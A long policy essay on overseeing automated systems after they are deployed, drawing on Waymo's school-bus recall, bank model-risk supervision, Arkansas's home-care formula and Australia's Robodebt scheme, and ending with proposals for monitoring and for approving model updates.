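Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March. The NTSB is investigating a violation in Austin on 25 March, so this would mean roughly 20 weeks of school without a citation. Even at an average of one citation every four weeks, a gap that long would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If the claim is correct, and the cameras and ticketing worked as before, something Waymo did after the recall probably helped. But a citation requires somebody to record the violation and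 issue a ticket, and many places have no cameras on their buses.

Waymo argued after the November update that its cars were better than human drivers around school buses. The safety engineer Phil Koopman's rough estimate, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, was that they were perhaps ten times worse. Deciding between these claims requires knowing how many stopped school buses the cars encountered. In December 2025, NHTSA requested that number for every vehicle, along with video and Waymo's own analyses (NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025)). The agency can therefore get the figures it needs to calculate a rate, but it had to open an investigation to ask for them.

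### What a recall means when the fix comes first

In an ordinary recall, the maker declares a safety defect, writes to the owners and repairs their cars for free. Repairs can take years, and the usual measure of progress is the share of cars repaired. Waymo owns its cars, so it had no other owners to notify. It repaired all 3,067 of them with an over-the-air software update, finishing 23 days before it filed the recall.

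The filing still matters because it puts the fault and its cause on the public record and gives NHTSA a specific remedy to question later. But the share of cars repaired, already 100%, shows only that the cars had received the software. Waymo relied on its own validation before release to check that they would now stop for buses, and no outside body had to test the fix first.

This makes the repair much faster than the check. Waymo finished installing the fix eight weeks after the first case it knew of, but the loop time is already more than 14 months because nobody outside the company has yet shown that the fix works. A deadline for reporting results after each update would make more sense than requiring approval beforehand, because children would be at risk while the cars waited for the better software. For instance, NHTSA could require the company to report how many stopped buses its cars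 met and how many they passed in the first 30 school days, and compare those figures with the ones from before the fix.

### Who could have taken the cars off the road

The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. Four days later, NHTSA wrote to ask whether Waymo had agreed. Waymo had not, and a district spokesperson told Community Impact that the company "disagreed with our risk assessment and refused to cease operations" (*Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses*, 2025).

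The district could do little more than threaten to sue and issue tickets of $300 each. Tickets for all 24 violations would have cost Waymo $7,200. The NTSB can only make recommendations, and Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months. Koopman points out that a human with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence. He suggests a points system that would force a company to stop, or to avoid certain places or times, after repeated dangerous violations.

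The main argument against a shutdown is that people would still travel, and many would ride with human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses. In Waymo's published research, its cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, so taking them off the road for eight hours a day might have caused more injuries than it prevented. This is a serious objection to stopping the whole fleet, but a weaker one to narrower measures, such as routing cars away from stopped buses or putting safety drivers in the cars during school hours.

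Waymo has itself chosen limits of this kind in other cases. In spring 2026 it found that its cars might drive into floodwater on faster roads. It tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps in every affected car by 20 April, as NHTSA (2026) confirmed, and filed a recall on 6 May while still working on a permanent repair. When its cars were at risk of driving into closed construction zones on freeways, it restricted freeway driving until it had new software.

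California's permits give that choice to a regulator as well. In August 2023, weeks before the dragging, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed. A permit therefore allows a step between doing nothing and a full ban. But because the regulator can stop a company's business within days, the company has a strong reason to play down a bad crash. A permit system therefore needs evidence that doesn't come only from the company.

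### The argument over reporting

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, has called the Standing General Order burdensome. The industry also objects that the published crash counts make companies with better data look more dangerous. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) reports that NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, defended the 2025 changes, arguing that companies should spend less time on "unnecessary process". Ending duplicate reports fits that aim, because a second report of the same crash rarely adds anything.

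On the other side, Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that mandatory reporting remains essential to NHTSA's work. Critics can also point out that a company can ask NHTSA to withhold from the public the software version, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the description of what happened. Without the software version, outsiders can't tell whether an update made things worse.

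Filing a form for each minor scrape takes staff time and reveals little about the software. A quarterly total of miles driven and traffic violations, split by software version, would probably be less work for a robotaxi company, which already collects much of this data, and far more useful to NHTSA. Compiling these totals would be harder for makers of privately owned cars, who don't receive data from every vehicle.

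### Britain and the United Nations

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to keep monitoring self-driving cars after it authorises them. Before a car may drive itself, the government must authorise it, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. The government bases its decision on safety principles, which must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Once the cars are in use, the Secretary of State for Transport must have arrangements for assessing their general performance against the same principles, and must publish reports on the results.

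The Act also deals with several of the American problems. The government can require police and local authorities to report incidents, so footage like Austin's could reach the regulator without a news story. It can order a company to correct a fault, fine it, or suspend the authorisation. Withholding or falsifying safety information is a crime, with a heavier penalty if someone then dies or is seriously injured. None of this is in effect yet, and the government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Much will also depend on the detailed regulations, including the rules on what data companies must hand over.

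UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver is free to look away. To get a system approved, the manufacturer must have a process for monitoring crashes its system causes, dealing with safety gaps it discovers and updating the cars. The manufacturer must also report critical incidents to the authority that approved the system.

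A broader UN regulation would extend such duties to automated driving in general, including robotaxis. The UN's working party on automated vehicles adopted a draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which scheduled a vote for June. On that timetable, the regulation would take effect in early 2027 in countries that approve vehicles before sale. A parallel version is meant for countries where manufacturers certify their own cars, such as the United States. A country that votes for that version must start its own procedure for considering the rule but doesn't have to adopt it.

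## Bank supervision of models in use

NHTSA had to open an investigation before it could ask how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars had encountered, but bank examiners can ask for that kind of figure at any time. A bank must show examiners its records, and it can't operate without a licence. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, while the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervise state-chartered banks alongside state regulators. Examiners report on each bank every 12 or 18 months and monitor the larger ones continuously.

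Banks have used statistical models for decades to approve loans, estimate losses and catch fraud, so their supervisors had a method for overseeing models in use well before the recent growth of AI.

### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, centers on "effective challenge", which means criticism of a model by objective, informed people who can get it changed. These people need the right incentives, technical competence and influence, and influence is the hardest to arrange. Validators, the staff who check models, had to have explicit authority to challenge developers, and their boss needed enough standing in the bank to get problems fixed.

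The guidance said that validators should generally not be people who built the model, used it or had a stake in the result. It also warned against relying on users to report problems, because they seldom question a model whose errors benefit them. A sales manager with lending targets, for instance, has little reason to complain that a model approves too many loans.

Validation had three parts. Validators examined the model's design and the evidence for it. They monitored the model in use, tracking how often staff overrode its answers, since frequent overrides suggest a fault. In back-testing, they compared its predictions with real outcomes from a period the developers had not used to build it. Banks were to review every model at least once a year and to validate material changes. When developers adjusted a model, the bank was to test the old and new versions against the same outcomes.

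### What replaced it

On 17 April 2026 the three federal agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. It keeps effective challenge, monitoring and the comparison of model outputs with actual outcomes, but drops the yearly review and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, also withdrew the examiners' handbook on models and 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

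SR 26-2 covers ordinary machine learning but leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must decide for themselves how to control these systems. The agencies said in April that they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI.

In November the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for AI, which it calls "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. The framework lists 16 topics for examiners to consider, including monitoring, testing and suppliers (OCC, 2026). The OCC advises them to look at what a system can do, since a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. But the framework sets no expectations for banks, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026). *State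 bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published their own examination questions and risk tiers in September.

Banks now have fuller guidance on checking a conventional credit score than on checking an agent that moves money. This is odd, although it is reasonable not to write detailed rules about a technology that changes every few months. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must still manage these risks.

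Britain has kept firmer expectations. The Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, applies to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Its five principles cover identifying models, governing them, developing them, validating them independently and limiting the damage from weak ones. Each bank must make a named senior manager responsible for the whole arrangement. The statement's definition of a model includes systems with qualitative outputs, so it can cover generative AI.

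### A loan model that predicts too few defaults

Suppose a national bank with $50 billion in assets uses a machine-learning model to approve personal loans. The model predicted that 400 of the 10,000 loans made in one month would default within a year, but 480 did. All the numbers here are invented.

If borrowers defaulted independently of each other, the standard deviation would be $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.04 \times 0.96} \approx 19.6$ loans, and 80 extra defaults would be almost impossible by chance. But a weak economy hurts many borrowers at once. If economic conditions alone move the total with a standard deviation of 60 loans, the combined figure is

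$$\sqrt{19.6^2 + 60^2} \approx 63$$

and a sound model would produce a result this bad about one year in ten.

The monitoring team therefore splits the loans by where they came from. The bank has recently begun taking applications through a price-comparison website. Among the 2,000 borrowers who applied through the website, the model predicted 80 defaults, and 150 occurred. Among the other 8,000, it predicted 320 defaults, and 330 occurred. A weak economy would probably have hurt both groups, so the model probably fails to account for something about the website's customers.

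The validators find that the model treats incomes that applicants enter on the website as if the bank had verified them. They have the bank require a higher score from those applicants until developers fix the model. The bank could have acted sooner by tracking missed payments in the first three months, the kind of early-warning measure SR 11-7 recommended for models that predict far ahead.

An examiner who reads the monitoring report can issue a matter requiring attention (MRA), a written finding that the bank's board must address. Since 2 November 2026, an OCC and FDIC rule in the Federal Register (2026) has limited MRAs. The examiner must show that an imprudent practice has materially harmed the bank's finances, could reasonably be expected to do so, or threatens the deposit insurance fund. Otherwise, the examiner must cite a breach of banking law, which the agencies intend to do only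 for substantive breaches. Failing to follow guidelines doesn't count as a breach.

If each extra default costs $10,000, the 80 defaults cost $800,000, a very small loss for a bank of this size. The examiner could then offer only a "supervisory observation", without asking for a correction or tracking whether the bank makes one. If the same fault affected 400,000 loans, it would cost $32 million a year, and a finding would be more plausible. The agencies set no figure and declined to require examiners to quantify the harm, because they thought this would give a false sense of precision.

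The OCC's manual for examiners, *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), sets out the next steps. The finding must describe one concern, its cause, its consequences, the correction required and the bank's commitment to make it. A bank that can't commit during the examination gets 30 days to do so. The deadline for the correction depends on urgency, and examiners normally check progress every quarter.

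| Month | Step in the invented case |
|---|---|
| 0 | The bank starts lending through the website |
| 14 | The monitoring report shows too many defaults |
| 16 | Validators find the cause and the bank tightens approvals |
| 19 | The examiner issues a finding |
| 20 | The bank commits to a repair by month 26 |
| 26 | The repaired model goes into use |
| 28 | Examiners confirm the repair and close the finding |
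| 38 | The first loans approved by the repaired model reach one year |

Examiners must confirm that a repair is effective, but the manual forbids them to keep a finding open to see whether the repair lasts. The agencies argue that old findings distract boards from current problems. That argument makes more sense for a missing policy than for a model whose predictions take a year to test. In month 28, examiners would have to rely on old loans rescored by the new model and on early missed payments. They could close the finding and still ask for the one-year results in month 38. If the bank's internal audit department is rated satisfactory and has checked the repair, examiners must rely substantially on its work, so most of the checking may happen inside the bank.

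### What the public never sees

Every step in the table is normally confidential. Outsiders can see the bank's total loan losses in its accounts, but not that a model caused some of them. They would usually learn of the dispute only if it led to a formal enforcement order. The OCC's manual on findings was not public until August 2026, according to OCC (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026) reports that the agency was reviewing all its outstanding findings to see whether they concerned material financial risk. The public can't check which findings about models the agency kept.

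Supervisors keep their findings secret because publishing them could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, and because banks may be franker with examiners who won't publish what they hear. But secrecy also stops other banks from learning about a fault in a model they may share. Supervisors could publish the type of model, the fault and how long it took to fix without naming the bank.

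The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 made public details of bank supervision that are usually hidden. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, the bank's internal model had shown that rising interest rates would hurt it. In April 2022 the bank changed the model's assumptions about how long depositors would leave their money, which made the risk look smaller without reducing it. Supervisors issued a finding about its management of interest-rate risk that November, four months before it collapsed. When it failed, the bank had 31 open findings. Supervisors had access to the bank and knew of many of its problems, but did not force it to fix them in time.

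The OCC and FDIC say their new rule would still have allowed an early finding in that case, because a sharp rise in rates was reasonably foreseeable during 2022. Critics of the rule commented that weak policies and controls are often the first sign of trouble, before any financial harm is foreseeable. The agencies answered that this did not match their experience. For models, the critics have the better argument. A bank that stops comparing predictions with outcomes may have no losses to show an examiner, because the comparison would have revealed them.

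### Guidance that works like a rule

SR 11-7 was formally guidance, but a bank that ignored it could expect criticism from its examiners. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that the Government Accountability Office concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit rules to Congress. One commenter on the 2026 rule complained that examiners' findings had moved decisions from public rulemaking into private supervision of individual banks.

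This is a fair complaint, since banks had no formal chance to contest a standard that affected them all. But the flexibility was useful, because SR 11-7 described models broadly enough to cover machine learning years later without an amendment. The agencies have now resolved the conflict by weakening the guidance. They could instead have used notice and comment to adopt a short binding rule requiring banks to monitor important models and compare their outputs with outcomes, and left the methods to guidance.

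It is also unclear how binding findings are. A bank must correct the problem, but under the new rule failing to do so is not by itself an unsafe practice that would justify an enforcement order. The American Action Forum, a think tank sympathetic to the rule, calls findings "nonbinding but influential". Consumer Finance Monitor says it is not yet clear whether examiners will change how they work. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

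### Explaining refusals when the model keeps changing

US lenders generally have 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant their decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses must give its main reasons or offer to provide them on request. The reasons must be specific and must be the ones the lender actually used, so "you did not meet our standards" is not enough.

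A bank that updates its model every week could refuse an applicant under one version and write the letter explaining why three versions later. It therefore has to keep the original version, or at least the reasons for the refusal, along with the applicant's data. After each update, it also needs to recheck that the software producing the reasons still describes the model correctly. Updates can make the letters less useful even when they are accurate. An applicant might pay down a credit card because the first letter mentioned high balances, then apply again and be refused because the new version gives more weight to a short credit history.

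Bank regulators and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau split the supervision of these letters. At banks with more than $10 billion in assets, the OCC and FDIC will not issue findings for breaches of federal consumer financial law, because that is the Bureau's job. In the invented case, the OCC's examiner could pursue the defaults, but the Bureau would handle a repair that produced false reasons for refusal.

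### Suppliers who change the model

A bank may use a model that it did not build and does not control. SR 26-2 acknowledges that suppliers may withhold code, data and methods, but still advises banks to monitor the models they buy and compare the models' outputs with actual outcomes. It does not cover generative AI, even though the supplier of a general-purpose model can replace that model with a new version overnight.

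The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms in 2024 and found that a third of their AI uses came from outside suppliers, up from 17% in 2022. Of the firms using AI, 46% reported only a partial understanding of the technology, and 34% reported a complete understanding. It is hard to monitor a system properly without understanding it, though the figures don't show how many firms check predictions against outcomes.

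A contract can require notice of changes and let the bank keep the old version while it tests the new one. Small banks may lack the bargaining power to get those terms, but they can still test for changes themselves. For example, a bank that uses a language model to read incomes from payslips could run it each morning on the same 200 payslips, for which staff already know the right answers. If an update made the model misread 2% of payslips, the chance of at least one error in the set would be $1 - 0.98^{200}$, or about 98%. The test would not catch problems with kinds of payslips that aren't in the set.

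Confidentiality also makes repairs harder, because a supplier can't easily fix a fault if the bank can't show it the examiners' finding. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) asked the government to let banks share supervisory information with suppliers when the banks need to answer examiners, and a narrow permission would be sensible. In September 2026 the agencies also asked for comments on new guidance about outside suppliers, in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

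### Whether other fields should copy it

Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners have the tools to keep banks' AI safe. The case for using these tools elsewhere is that an examiner can see a system's performance decline before anyone reports an injury. Under the EU AI Act, the vendor of a hiring tool must monitor it but may never have to show anyone the results. A standing examiner would read the results routinely and could ask who at the company had the power to stop the tool. Yearly outside audits of frontier developers would provide some of this oversight, but with less frequent contact.

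The main objection is cost. Banks need to employ validators, keep records and assign staff to answer examiners, and supporters of the new rule complained that this work takes up a growing share of employees' time. Stationing examiners at every company that sells a hiring tool would make little sense, but a regulator could reserve them for a few large suppliers whose faults would affect many customers at once.

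Examiners' closeness to the firm is a harder problem. Those who work with the same managers for years may come to accept their explanations, and may hope to work for them later. Rotating examiners and publishing anonymised findings would help, but supervisors also need the power to act on what they see. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged regulators to scrap their new limits on examiners' findings, warning that the limits could obstruct oversight of growing risks from AI.

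## Public agencies, where changing a model can change a rule

The bank in the invented example could tighten its loan approvals as soon as its validators found the fault, without asking permission. A public agency often can't, because its model determines what someone is legally entitled to. A rejected borrower can try another lender, but a disabled person whose state cuts her home care has nowhere else to apply. If the agency uses one formula for everyone in a programme, changing the formula may legally count as making a new rule. The agency must then put the change through notice and comment, so that the people affected can object before it takes effect.

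### Arkansas's formula for home care

Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for aides who help disabled people wash, dress and eat at home. For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to set each person's weekly hours, commonly up to 56, according to a case summary by the legal research service midpage (2017). In January 2016, the state's Department of Human Services began setting the hours with a system called Resource Utilization Groups instead. The system sorted people into tiers based on an assessment, and each tier had a fixed number of hours that nurses could not adjust.

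The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* explains that the department made the change because the federal Medicaid agency had approved the new programme on the understanding that Arkansas would use an objective tool. A formula also gives two people with the same assessment the same hours, while two nurses might give them different hours.

The department applied the formula to about 8,000 people (Associated Press, 2018). According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016), 47% of participants lost hours. The recipients who later sued in state court said they lost an average of 43% of their hours (Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*). Some of them went without food, stayed in soiled clothing or missed treatments.

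The first lawsuit, in federal court, concerned the notice given to Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, had advanced dementia and used a feeding tube. The new system had cut her care from 46 hours a week to 35. The judge ordered the department to restore her hours until it explained in writing the specific reasons for the cut. The ruling covered only her, but the department promised to give everyone reasons. Written reasons help people dispute their own assessments, but they don't help someone whose assessment is correct if the formula applied to it is wrong.

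Seven recipients therefore sued in state court in January 2017 over how the department had adopted the formula. Arkansas law requires public notice of a proposed rule, and the department had published a notice for the new programme in late 2015. The recipients pointed out that this notice did not specifically disclose the new method of setting hours. The department replied that it had substantially complied with the law and that recipients knew about the change anyway.

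In November 2017, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the cuts in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. It found that the recipients were likely to win their claim that the notice was inadequate, and that money could not make up for the lost care. They also didn't have to exhaust the department's own appeals before suing. The ruling makes sense, since people can't comment on a formula that the notice doesn't mention.

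### What the recipients won

On 14 May 2018 a county judge barred the department from using the formula until it had properly adopted a rule allowing its use. The department proposed an emergency rule, and a legislative committee approved it the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The rule contained the same formula and is dated 18 May in the state's register, *Arkansas Administrative Rules*.

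The judge also blocked the emergency rule and held the department in contempt for skipping public comment. The state's Supreme Court disagreed in April 2019. According to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the department had validly used the emergency procedure, so it had not disobeyed the judge.

The legal victory on notice therefore delayed the formula but didn't show that anything was wrong with it. The state abandoned it for good mostly because of political pressure. The recipients' lawyer recounts in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* how Legal Aid of Arkansas, its clients and other disabled and elderly people campaigned against the system, partly by giving journalists information. The legislature eventually told the state to get rid of it.

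The replacement caused new disputes. Three people had been receiving 30 to 33 hours of care a week when the state switched systems again. The department ended one person's care and cut the others' hours significantly, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Huge win for Medicaid recipients in the federal 8th Circuit Court* (2022). The three won in a federal appeals court in December 2022. The next year the department agreed to pay $460,000 and change the programme (Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023)). In May 2026 the National Health Law Program and other groups announced a similar lawsuit over an algorithm that cuts home care in Nebraska.

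### Whether retraining makes a new rule

*Ledgerwood* concerned a switch from nurses to a formula, and the 2017 ruling came at an early stage of the case. It doesn't settle what an agency must do when it updates a formula that it adopted lawfully. Some updates are easier to classify than others:

| Change to a lawfully adopted model | Is it a new rule? |
|---|---|
| Repairing code that ignores a diagnosis the published rule counts | Probably not, because the software now follows the rule |
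| Cutting a tier from 24 hours a week to 20 | Probably yes, because everyone in the tier is entitled to less |
| Retraining the model on last year's assessments | Unclear |

When the agency retrains a model, it can argue that the public approved the method and that the weights are technical details. Recipients can answer that the weights determine how many hours they get. The recipients have the better argument if retraining moves many people to a different tier, because the fault in Arkansas was that people didn't know what would determine their hours. If an update changes almost nobody's hours, a new round of public comment would do little to protect recipients.

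The federal Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules about benefits and grants from notice and comment, although other laws require it for some programmes, including Medicare. The same retraining could therefore need public comment in a state programme but not in a federal one. Whether or not comment is required, the reasoning in Jacobs's case suggests that anyone who loses hours after an update should get specific reasons in writing.

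### Robodebt and the rulings that changed nothing

Lawsuits like these are slow and rare, but agencies hear thousands of ordinary appeals, which can reveal that a method is wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how an agency can receive that feedback for years and keep using the method. The scheme used simple automation rather than AI to look for benefit overpayments made between 2010 and 2018. It compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their employers' yearly figures from the tax office.

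If a person didn't explain a difference, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period, often the whole year. Suppose someone earned A\$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income for the other 13 fortnights. The system would divide the A\$26,000 by 26, count A\$1,000 as income in every fortnight on benefits, and issue a demand for repayment. Australian law bases benefits on what people actually earn in each fortnight.

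Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry. Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for details where necessary. From September 2016, the Department of Human Services sent 20,000 notices a week and left it to recipients to prove the figures wrong. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. By late January 2017, the system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had processed.

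People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which made a fresh decision on the evidence. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that raising debts this way was unlawful, and he ruled the same way four more times that year. The commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied with a debt based on averaging and 114 in which it accepted the averaging, according to the Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The commission found that those 114 decisions had not considered the law that might make averaging unlawful.

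The department followed the tribunal's instructions for each person who had appealed and kept averaging everyone else's income. It never appealed against Carney's rulings. An appeal would have taken the question to a higher level of the tribunal, where decisions are public. First-level decisions were unpublished, so other recipients couldn't learn that the method had failed.

The failure to learn from the tribunal began with routine work. Investigators later examined how Annette Musolino and other senior officials had handled legal advice.

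The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) cleared Musolino and three others of corrupt conduct. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the royal commission that she had not read a key 2017 ruling, because 400 staff could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). That is about 33 decisions per person a year, and the department needed to study only those that rejected its method.

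Other checks also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into Robodebt in early 2017. The Ombudsman's report that April accepted that the system raised accurate debts from the available information, and ministers then cited it against critics. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the original proposal for Cabinet. It judged both to be corrupt but found too little admissible evidence for criminal charges. In August 2018 outside solicitors advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but officials neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it.

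Two Federal Court cases forced a change in 2019. In the first, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. It also asked the Solicitor-General for an opinion, who advised that averages alone could not prove a debt. The government stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019, 32 months after Carney's first ruling.

The Australian government later refunded A\$746 million to about 381,000 people, or nearly A\$2,000 each, and wrote off another A\$1.751 billion. In June 2026 a judge approved A\$475 million in further compensation for about 125,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government above A\$2.4 billion. The budget package that introduced Robodebt, which the royal commission called "neither fair nor legal", was supposed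 to save A\$1.7 billion over five years.

### Making appeals useful

The royal commission recommended that officials identify important tribunal rulings and bring them to senior staff, and that the tribunal's successor publish them. It also wanted agencies to publish their algorithms, and asked the government to consider a body that could audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

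Progress since then has been uneven. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four agencies and found that they generally handled individual appeals properly, but most had no agency-wide approach to learning from the results. It recommended quarterly reports to senior executives that include how often the tribunal overturned the agency's decisions.

Suppose an agency normally loses 20% of its appeals but loses 24 of the first 60 about a new scoring model (the numbers are invented). At its usual rate, it would expect to lose 12, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{60 \times 0.2 \times 0.8} \approx 3.1$. Losing 24 by chance would be very unlikely, so the agency should investigate the model. The agency doesn't need such a count if a ruling finds the method itself unlawful, because that ruling applies to everyone whose case the agency decided that way.

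Appeals still give an incomplete picture. People rarely appeal against a mistake in their favour, and those who most need help may be least able to appeal. Appeals also take time. Cases about decisions by Services Australia, the successor to the Department of Human Services, took a median of 16 weeks in 2023–24. So an agency also needs to recheck a random sample of decisions that nobody has challenged.

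An agency does not always accept a tribunal's ruling, either. In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services was recalculating some older debts. Two months later the department announced that it would follow its own reading of the law. The department may be right about the law, but an agency that disagrees with a ruling should appeal and let a court decide.

### What US federal agencies must do

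Memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget, or OMB, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, sets the current US policy. It dates from April 2025 and applies its strictest requirements to high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. This covers AI that decides who gets benefits, even if an official approves each decision. Agencies must do seven things:

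- test the system before using it
- assess its likely effects, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop it
- monitor it for declining performance and harm
- train the staff who use it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a way for the system to fail safely
- give people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public send feedback

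Agencies had to document these practices by 3 April 2026 and safely stop using any high-impact AI that didn't comply. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

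The memorandum also requires a plan for reassessing a system after a "significant modification", meaning a change that makes earlier evaluations or documentation misleading. Retraining that alters many people's benefits would probably qualify. But the reassessment happens inside the agency, and the memorandum only recommends ways of consulting the public. It doesn't specify when an update becomes a new rule.

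The policy's definition of AI leaves a larger gap, because it excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. A federal version of Robodebt would fall outside the policy, however many people it harmed. Legislators who want to prevent another Robodebt would do better to base such duties on what a system decides than on how it works.

### What the inventories show

Agencies must publish a list of their AI uses at least once a year. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies about the April deadline and compared their answers with these lists.

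| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed monitoring as unfinished and the independent review as incomplete |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
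| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as lower-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use; its remaining deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Had posted no updated inventory |

The deadline led some agencies to withdraw systems. Reclassification is harder to judge. The two uses that the Department of Energy reclassified were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. These may well not be the main basis for any important decision, but an agency could also reclassify a risky system to avoid the work. FedScoop found that few agencies were using waivers. Energy had one for a document search tool that it did not class as high-impact.

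The missing inventories matter more. Homeland Security uses an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs during law enforcement operations, and the public could not check whether the app met the requirements. Even a complete inventory mainly shows that an agency says it has done the required work, not how often the system is wrong or how many people win their appeals.

### Silent changes and known errors

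Procedure matters because people can't object to a change they don't know about. Arkansas's recipients had grounds to challenge the formula in state court because the law required notice, and the temporary order protected them while the case continued. Without a notice requirement, an agency could lower thousands of people's benefits through a software update and describe it as maintenance.

The opposing argument is that procedure also keeps bad formulas in place. Suppose a lawfully adopted formula gives no extra time for feeding tubes, and 150 people each receive ten fewer hours of care a week than they need as a result. Even if everyone acknowledges the mistake, officials must collect comments before changing the rule. If the change takes 26 weeks, those people lose a total of 39,000 hours of care.

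This is a strong argument for faster repairs, but the two cases don't support dropping notice. Arkansas brought its formula back within days through an emergency rule, so an agency can move fast when it wants to. Robodebt's method had no legal basis, and the department could have stopped using it without changing any rule. It didn't because officials refused to accept that the method was wrong.

A sensible compromise would treat increases and cuts differently. The agency could restore missing hours immediately under a temporary rule and take comments afterwards, while any general cut would have to wait for comments. Many updates help some people and hurt others, so the agency could let those who would lose hours keep them in the meantime. If 200 people would each lose three hours a week and the process takes 20 weeks, the agency would pay for 12,000 extra hours of care, which at \$20 an hour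 would cost \$240,000. A programme with a fixed budget might struggle to find the money, but otherwise disabled people would lose care because of an untested update.

### Approving a range of updates at once

An agency could also ask for comments on a range of future updates, much as the FDA authorises planned changes to a medical device. The proposed rule would specify the data for retraining, the tests each new version must pass and the largest allowed change in anyone's hours. The agency could then release any update within those limits, publish the results and give reasons to everyone who lost hours. An update outside the limits would need a new round of comments.

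The limits have to apply to the total change since the public last commented. If each update may cut a person's hours by 2%, ten updates could reduce 30 hours a week to $30 \times 0.98^{10} \approx 24.5$, even though no single cut would look serious.

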